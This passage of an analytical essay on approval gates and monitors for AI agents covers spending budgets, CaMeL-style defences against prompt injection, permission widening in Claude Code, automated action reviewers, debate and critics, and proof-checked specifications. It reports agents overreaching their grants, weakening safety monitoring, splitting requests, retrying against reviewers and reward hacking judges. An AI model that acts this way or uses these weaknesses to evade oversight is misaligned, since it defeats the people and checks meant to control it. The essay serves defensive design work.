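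The calculation assumed one harmful request a day. A proposer that wants to move $1,000,000 can ask for $5,000 two hundred times. If the approver agrees to every request, the whole sum leaves the account. If the approver catches 13.6% of them, the expected loss is $864,000, exactly what it was before the cap. The company therefore also needs a *cumulative budget*, which limits the total that all approvals can release in a period. If its ordinary payments come to about $10,000 a day, it might set the budget at $20,000:

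| Rule | Expected loss with 1 harmful request a day | Expected loss with 200 harmful requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000,000 per approval | $864,000 | $172,800,000 |
| Up to $5,000 per approval | $4,320 | $864,000 |
| Up to $5,000 per approval and $20,000 a day | $4,320 | At most $20,000 |

In general, let $h$ be the number of harmful requests a day, $c$ the share the approver catches, $L$ the cap and $B$ the daily budget. Then

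$$\text{expected daily loss}\ \le\ \min\big(h(1-c)L,\ B\big).$$

The budget is the only term that does not depend on how many harmful requests the agent sends or how well the approver reads them.

When a proposer splits a large request, it can also help to freeze all the agent's later payments after one refusal until somebody investigates. The approver then gets many chances to stop the series. With a 13.6% chance of refusal per request, an average of about 6.4 payments would go through before the first refusal, for an expected loss of about $32,000. This assumes that the approver's judgments are independent, which is optimistic, because someone who sees nothing wrong with the first $5,000 payment will probably see nothing wrong with the second.

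People seem to find accumulated harm harder to spot than harm visible in a single request. With the most helpful prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, participants approved 22 of 80 requests that broke a rule only in combination with earlier steps, compared with 7 of 40 that broke one on their own. The samples are small, but software should be adding up past requests anyway, and few systems do this well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, lists limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

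Attaching the count to the company's bank account prevents two ways of getting around the limit. An agent can spread its requests over ten approvers if each approver has a separate budget, and an agent that can start other agents can multiply its allowance if the budget is per agent.

For the archive, the company could let billing hold write access to at most three folders at a time. The agent that asks for one more folder every night would then exceed the limit on the fourth night. The limit is crude, because a fourth folder might be reasonable, but it lets the company decide in advance which requests to count together.

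### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

Budgets limit totals, but within them an agent can still attempt whatever its tools allow. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which comes from Google DeepMind, restricts an agent to steps planned from the user's own instruction. Suppose the engineer tells the operations agent to find out why billing failed and send the reason to the finance team. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe a process that would run like this:

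1. A planning model reads the engineer's instruction but not the log. It writes a short program that reads the billing log, extracts the cause of the failure and sends it to the finance team.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the log, a second model reads the log and extracts it. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees what it read.
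4. The interpreter stores the extracted text with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code inspects the call and the labels, and allows or denies it.

A planted instruction in the log can corrupt the extracted text, but it can't add a step to the program. The labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, Capabilities for Machine Learning. They differ from Hardy's tokens because they describe a piece of data and don't give access to anything. The engineer's instruction is a loose kind of designation, because the plan may message the finance team only if the engineer asked for that.

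Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as sending email while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of CaMeL's released code, run through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter or the choice of model may explain part of the gap between CaMeL's two completion rates. Both results suggest that the protection makes agents considerably less useful.

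Later work has applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the last result, which CaMeL forbids. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead had the planning model write a branch in advance for every situation it expected, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted text could not add a branch, but misleading content on the screen could still affect which planned branches ran, giving whoever controlled that content some influence over the outcome.

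Companies also connect agents so that one gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can then fail even if every agent uses it, because text that the first agent treated as untrusted data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. They call this "boundary laundering". Passing instructions and data through separate channels prevented it. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. The separate channels also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models.

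The principle doesn't apply to every kind of tool. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style gate on shell commands and found no clear drop in successful attacks, though the paper limits this conclusion to the simplified version. The text of a shell command often doesn't reveal its effects, so Kim and colleagues monitor what a command does instead of trying to predict it.

When an action involves sensitive data, CaMeL can block it or ask the user to confirm it, according to the technology site TechSpot, which notes that frequent confirmations could frustrate people. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of confirmation to reduce these requests. Reading open data would need no confirmation, changes within the user's own environment would need light confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and irreversible or external actions would need strong confirmation.

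An open-ended instruction causes a deeper difficulty. If the engineer says "fix the billing job", the right fix depends on the log, which the planning model is not allowed to read. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit on such designs, which can't follow a sequence of steps specified only in the untrusted data. The agent has to ask the engineer for a new instruction, giving a reason that the second model drafted after reading the log. Tallam and Miller observe that CaMeL does not inspect what the agent tells its user in the end, so a planted instruction can reach the engineer inside a summary. If the engineer acts on it, the engineer becomes the confused deputy in place of the agent.

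CaMeL also trusts the planning model. It mainly protects against text written by outsiders, but an agent that puts too much weight on getting the invoices out could write a bad plan without reading any such text. The policies would still check each tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole plan before any of it runs. An operator can state a rule such as "nobody isolates a computer from the network without approval from the incident team", and software searches every path through the plan for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the offending path to the planning model for repair. For the archive, such a check could establish that no path reaches the grant without the engineer's approval, though the engineer might still approve it for a bad reason.

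### How narrow grants widen

All these limits depend on a grant staying as narrow as it was when it was made, but in practice people widen grants to avoid further prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. The share allowing any shell command was 5%, and another 43% had rules that let an interpreter such as Python run with any input, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

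A rule that allows Python names only one program, but that program runs whatever script it receives, and a script can delete files or send data anywhere. UpGuard, a security company that studied 18,470 Claude configuration files from public code repositories, explains that such rules can arise when a prompt offers to allow a command with any arguments, which saves the user from approving each slightly different version. According to Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently for a shell command in a given project directory.

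Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of a permission check, since the authority may have changed. The exact gate avoids this by making each approval valid once. A "don't ask again" button turns an approval of one exact action into an approval of every similar action, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's automated check partly undoes this by ignoring rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

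Even careful rules set in advance can let overreach through. In Yan's study, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group that answered every prompt. The rules were rarely reckless, and 114 of the 140 were "ask". Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. An "ask" rule limits nothing by itself because it postpones the decision until the agent has an action ready and the user is busy.

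Better tools may help, but Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI's judgment. They left out CaMeL because it fixes its policies for everyone instead of letting each user set them.

An agent can also widen a grant by interpreting it broadly, even if nobody changes a setting. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. In a lower-stakes case described by Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. It had in effect treated permission to put the file in one place as permission to put it somewhere else. The automated check refused and asked the user what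 to do.

An executor outside the agent can prevent this by checking the actual grant instead of relying on how the agent reads it. Anthropic has gone further for a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company. Its check is designed never to approve these, even if the user asks. The user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

### Requests for more authority

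An agent can request a change to the limits. A payment agent might ask the approver to raise the cap from $5,000 to $1,000,000 because a large supplier is waiting. No spending limit applies to this request because it moves no money. But one mistaken approval returns the expected loss to as much as $864,000 a day until somebody notices, or to the daily budget if that stays in place. An agent that has used up its budget by noon can also ask for a larger one when urgent payments are waiting and refusal has become expensive.

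Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may change that, and so on. A request that looks harmless because it gives him no access to the file can still matter a great deal if it lets him change who has access.

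*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets agents edit files in the user's project folders without approval. It always requires approval for writes elsewhere in the home directory, because they could alter the agent's own permission settings. At Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated check could detect the mismatch because the person had said "read-only". When the agent proposes the access, as in the running example, there may be no such instruction to compare it with.

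The operations agent's request belongs to this group because its purpose is to give the service account a right it didn't have. A narrower grant helps as long as it is enough for the job. The company can also ensure that no grant includes the power to make further grants. But if billing really needs lasting access to the whole archive, a narrower grant would only postpone the decision, and somebody has to judge whether it does.

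For such decisions, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a lock with two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The company could require a finance manager's approval as well as the engineer's for any permanent change to the archive's permissions. But if the manager reads only the same three sentences from the agent, one misleading explanation can still lead both people to approve the change.

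## Deciding without the proposer's argument, or with opposing arguments

If one misleading explanation can persuade both the engineer and the finance manager, the company could stop showing it to them. An exact gate would still show them which action they were approving. This is one of several remedies for misjudging an action, all of which change what approvers read or how they decide.

### Withholding the argument

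Claude Code has an automated check that hides the proposer's argument from the approver, which is a model. The check stopped 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for human testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Before a potentially harmful action runs, software removes everything the agent wrote to explain the command and everything the agent's tools returned, such as the contents of files and web pages. The model then receives the user's messages and the bare command.

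Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could lead the check to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user had already agreed. It removes the tools' output because outsiders could plant instructions there. When Anthropic left both in, the check missed more actions in a set that went beyond what users had wanted. A version given only the commands missed the fewest, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

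An experiment in *Gaming the Judge* (2026) supports removing the proposer's argument. When an agent wrote confident, strategically framed reasoning, two model judges overestimated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, although the agent did its tasks no better.

This design makes the agent much like the hypothetical weaker proposer described earlier, which can ask for an action but can't influence what the approver knows about it. But the agent still chooses what to propose and when, and its words can still reach the approver through delegation. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it asked for looks authorized. Anthropic therefore also runs the check at the handoff, where it can still compare the instruction with what the user said.

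The check works in two passes. A quick one errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders only what the quick one flagged. Anthropic's March 2026 results show what the second pass gains and loses:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

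The second pass removes about 95% of the needless blocks, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

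Ji and colleagues independently tested the check on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. They found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not review file edits, which the agent could use to do harm.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated the user's earlier consent as broader than it was. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared work, and approving one action doesn't approve every similar action that follows. Removing the agent's prose could not have prevented these errors, because they came from misreading the user's words.

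Removing the argument also removes good reasons. If an agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the check can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The problem is worse for the billing request. The engineer hasn't asked for any change to the archive on the night of the failure, so the check would probably block the request for the whole archive. But it would probably also block a sound request for one folder until morning, because the reasons for it are in the logs. The decision would then go to a person, who would want to know the reasons. Hiding the argument therefore suits agents that carry out instructions better than agents whose job is to find out what needs doing.

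Some of the missing information can come from sources other than the agent. After Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The billing gate could show the engineer all recent changes to the job's settings, taken directly from the system that stores them. The engineer would see that afternoon's change even if the agent left it out. However, the company has to guess in advance which facts will matter.

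### Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI has for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and needs approval to act outside it. A separate agent rules on each request based on the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects. Trębacz and colleagues emphasize keeping the two roles separate. The main agent is trained to finish its task, so it may treat an approval gate as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

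In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of those refusals, so it stopped to ask a person 3 times instead of 720.

In synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed an outsider's planted instructions. Anthropic's check caught 83% of overeager actions, but those were real cases, so comparing that figure with the 90.3% doesn't show which system is better.

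A direct comparison from July 2026, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is also limited as evidence about the approvers, because most of the gap it found came from the agents themselves. None of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models using Anthropic's check, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol using Auto-review. Without any approver, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

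Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a scheming model, which could submit a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not see its actions. Both companies limit repeated attempts. Anthropic's check hands control to a person after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the check missed a given harmful action 17% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability $1-0.83^3$, or about 43%.

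### Adding an opponent

The approver can also hear an opponent's arguments, which adds information rather than withholding it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. An opponent also has a reason to reveal evidence that the proposer leaves out. In the billing case, an opponent with access to the logs could win by pointing to the changed settings.

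Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Consultancy resembles an ordinary approval gate, except that in most experiments the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Debate did better, but the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found smaller and less consistent gains from debate when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

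More recent studies with human judges are moderately encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, balancing the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

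An accuracy of 57.6% on a question with two possible answers is still not much better than chance. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of all judges. Approvers at a gate could rate their confidence and send doubtful cases for further review, though most cases might then need it.

Debate doesn't cancel the effect of style either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side's speeches used needless jargon, extra length or another style meant to exploit a bias. These styles shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only speeches that swayed at least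 one of six model judges, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. The study didn't test debates in which both sides used such styles, whose effects might partly offset each other.

### Critics

At an approval gate, it may be simpler to add a critic that is free to agree with the proposal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker models judging answers from stronger ones. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

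Where the critic helped, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. When the proposer defended its answer without a critic, the judge became more likely to agree whether or not the answer was right. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique and spare the approver a long exchange.

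The critic helped only when it recognized wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's opinion. A tired engineer might do the same, and could end up worse off with a poor critic than with none. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions before relying on a critic. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, though, because they tested only five pairings.

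Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with model judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Critics can also help during training, when a model might otherwise learn to win approval without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that set its reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%.

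In early runs, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. A 150-word limit prevented this but cut short some points that needed more room. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. An approver who has both a proposer and a critic may therefore face two persuaders. If the critic wins when it shouldn't, the approver usually refuses a good request, which could stop an urgent repair.

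The critic also needs its own access to the facts. If it reads only the operations agent's three sentences, it can question them but can't discover that somebody changed the billing job's settings.

### Making approvers write down their reasons

A gate can also make it harder to approve a proposal without thinking. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions each for improving a short research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, for example because they cited invented references. Half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason.

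| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% | 20 of 65 |
| Decision and written reason | 41% | 86% | 10 of 64 |

The requirement reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points without reducing acceptance of sound ones. Among students who didn't accept everything, it also raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to five.

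Many of the reasons were superficial. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote only something like "worth adding", and some repeated the benefits that the suggestion itself had promised. An engineer could likewise paste in the agent's explanation as their reason. Asking for the engineer's reason before showing the agent's would prevent that, but the engineer would need another source of facts. The effect might also wear off over hundreds of approvals, whereas the students made only eight decisions, and half the suggestions they saw were bad.

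Asking models for reasons seems to work differently. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed short programs and wrongly rejected 5.4 percentage points more of the correct ones when they had to explain their verdict and suggest a fix. Some of the supposedly correct programs turned out to have real defects, and accounting for these reduced the increase to 2.2 points. The share of faulty programs wrongly accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%, but the models were already catching nearly every planted bug, so there was little room for improvement. The requirement does lead to more wrong rejections, but it also gives developers a diagnosis and usually a working repair.

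### Approvers who decide separately

The two-key lock that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requires two people to say yes. Suppose each of them misses 30% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss a given request $0.3\times 0.3=9\%$ of the time. If they always miss the same requests, the second approver adds nothing and the rate stays at 30%. In general, if each approver misses a share $m$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

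$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

| Correlation between misses | Harmful requests that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

Approvers can make correlated errors without speaking to each other, because some requests are more misleading than others. Suppose half of the harmful requests are so well written that each approver misses 50% of them, while each misses only 10% of the rest. Each approver misses 30% overall, but both miss 13%, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent. The proposer's wording is one cause of the correlation, so a second approver usually adds more when the two work from different material. For instance, the engineer could read the agent's request while the finance manager sees only the exact change and the archive's rules.

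A second approver also blocks more good requests. If each independently refuses 10% of them, together they refuse 19%.

Discussion between approvers may not help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers by majority vote, 43.1% of the votes were correct before a debate and 62.5% after it. Some of the same people also discussed the debate before giving a final answer, and their individual accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. A gate usually requires every approver to agree, so the voting figures don't apply to it directly, but the discussion result gives little reason to have approvers confer before deciding.

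Discussion can even make model judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, so the size of each side mattered more than the evidence. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

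A company can also keep the person who decides from talking with the proposer, since conversation persuades people more than a written message does. One employee would question the proposer, and a second, who alone could approve requests, would read only the first employee's account. This protects the decision if the account is less persuasive than the proposer was. It fails if the first employee is convinced and argues the proposer's case just as well, or if the account repeats the proposer's selection of facts. A weaker model could restate the request instead, which would remove much of its tone and emphasis but not necessarily its selection of facts.

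There is little direct evidence on such arrangements. Researchers don't have a strongly superhuman persuader to test them against, and an experiment in which one model persuades another might mostly reveal weaknesses that people don't share.

### Whether a model approver is a new deputy

A model that approves actions on a user's behalf fits the five-step argument about confused deputies as well as the engineer does. It can release actions that the proposer can't carry out alone, and its answer depends partly on what the proposer submits, so replacing the engineer with a model only changes who the deputy is. The replacement may still be worthwhile, because a model doesn't get tired after fifty prompts and an operator can test it on thousands of cases in advance. But one weakness in a widely used model can affect every gate that relies on it, while human approvers at different companies vary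 in what they overlook.

Models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built to make decisions. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, a stronger approver may catch more of an older agent's mistakes but still share many of the mistakes that an equally strong agent makes.

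Forecasting errors are different from missed harmful requests, but if misses were equally correlated, two models that each missed 30% of harmful requests would both miss about 25% of them, compared with 9% if their misses were independent.

Adding more models to a panel then achieves little. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error. If $K$ judges each err with probability $\epsilon$ and their errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, it is

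$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\big].$$

With a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce this variance by only 20%. In the experiments, the best panel of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. A panel whose members made different mistakes might do better, but an operator would need to know those mistakes in advance to choose the members.

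An attentive human approver could add some of that variety, but Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed.

Someone also has to tell a model approver what to allow. For Claude Code's check, Anthropic supplies default rules, and users and their organizations can add others, all written in ordinary language. Some rules always block an action. Others don't apply if there is an exception or if the user asked for that exact action. One developer's exception can override an organization's rule of the second type, so organizations have to put their firm limits in a separate list that the software enforces before the check runs.

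The check ignores these settings if they are stored in a project's own folder, because otherwise anyone who contributed to the project could write rules for its approver. But the check and the agent both read the project's general instructions, so a mistake there can mislead both in the same way.

The agent's software can also help write the rules. If the check has blocked several actions and the user hasn't yet described which services and destinations to trust, Claude Code offers to draft the description. It scans the project and the commands that Claude ran in recent sessions, then proposes a list and sometimes additional rules. The user can only accept or discard the whole draft, but can edit individual entries afterwards.

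Here the user approves the rules that another approval gate will apply. Claude drafts what the user reads, and the draft may include destinations that Claude has been using, whether or not they should be trusted. The user has a good reason to accept the draft, because doing so will probably reduce interruptions. A false approval can do more damage here than at an ordinary permission prompt, because that gate will apply the mistaken entry in later sessions without another prompt.

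## Approving specifications and machine-checked proofs

An agent's words can sway any human or model approver that reads them, but not a proof checker, which is a small program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. With a proof checker, a person can approve a *specification* once, in advance, instead of reading each request. The specification states precisely what an action must and must not do. The agent then submits each action with a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker accepts or rejects it.

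### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this design in the 1990s for computers that have to run a stranger's program, such as a filter for network traffic inside the operating system. They called it *proof-carrying code*, and it works as follows:

1. The host computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory it was given.
2. The program's author compiles it and adds hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats.
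3. Software combines the code and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
5. The host computes the formula again from the code it received, and its checker tests the proof against that formula.
6. If the proof is valid, the host runs the code. Otherwise it rejects it.

Because the host computes the formula itself, the proof must be about the code that will run. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches the formula or the altered program also obeys the policy. The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program. A digital signature shows only who vouched for it, and even trusted authors make mistakes.

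The author finds the proof, which is the hard part, and may use any method, including an AI. The host's owner has to trust only the policy, the software that computes the formula, and the checker.

At an approval gate, the proposer's authority was everything it could do itself plus every action $a$ for which some message $m$ would win a yes. Here the only message that wins a yes is a valid proof that $a$ meets the specification $S$. If the checker works correctly, then

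$$\text{authority of the proposer} \subseteq P \cup \{a : a \text{ meets } S\}.$$

The decision no longer depends on the agent's message, so the agent gains nothing from better wording. But it can still choose the action it prefers among those that meet $S$, and a loose specification leaves it many to choose from.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues extend the idea from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Their framework has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states a property the system should have. A *verifier* supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be, for example, a proof or a bound on a probability. Proof-carrying code is a simple case in which the "world"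 is a processor whose behaviour engineers already know in detail.

Since 2024, the three parts have developed unevenly. AI systems now find machine-checkable proofs that experts could not find. World models are much further behind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision in which the next generation of agents learn models that a verifier can analyse. It cites early results, including models with a measurable error, as signs that this is feasible. Specifications have improved least, judging by the errors that researchers keep finding in them.

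### Theorems accepted before people understood them

The most striking examples of this design come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released proofs for 372 mathematical problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than known algorithms do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. But the Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step.

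The proof won acceptance even though Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Only some of the 372 results had a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors.

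A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can speed up answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it.

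The longest proofs are now too long for a person to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier for the engineer, one person would need 43,500 hours, or about 22 working years, to read them.

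A plausible prose proof is a poor substitute for a machine-checked one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind sweep of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". Some benchmarks therefore ignore the prose. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) publishes each conjecture as a Lean statement and counts it as solved if and only if a checking program accepts the AI's proof.

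A certificate can also lend credibility to claims it doesn't cover. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true inequality and asked it to put the argument into Lean. It returned a different, correct proof, which Lean accepted. They also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean estimate needs five and so proves less. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check establishes the theorem but not the written argument for it, though they don't say the paper is wrong. An agent could likewise give an approver a valid proof about access rights with an unproven explanation of why billing needs them.

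### A specification for the billing account

Suppose the company decides that the billing account may append to one folder for 24 hours and may not read or delete anything. "Append" here means adding new files without changing existing ones. Let $F$ be the folder, $T$ the time of the grant, and $r$ any request that the account makes to the archive. The specification is

$$\forall r:\quad \text{allowed}(r)\iff \text{op}(r)=\text{append}\ \land\ \text{place}(r)=F\ \land\ T\le \text{time}(r)<T+24\text{ h}.$$

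The left-to-right direction of the formula limits the account to appending, which rules out reading and deleting. The right-to-left direction ensures that billing can do its work. Without it, a permission system that refused every request would meet the specification.

The operations agent would submit a change to the permissions together with a proof that the formula holds once the change takes effect. This covers more than the fields on an exact gate's display. If the billing account belongs to a group that can read the whole archive, those fields could correctly show one folder and append-only access, but no valid proof would exist. Still, the proof leaves a good deal open:

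| Question | Does the proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can the account read or delete invoices, directly or through a group? | Yes |
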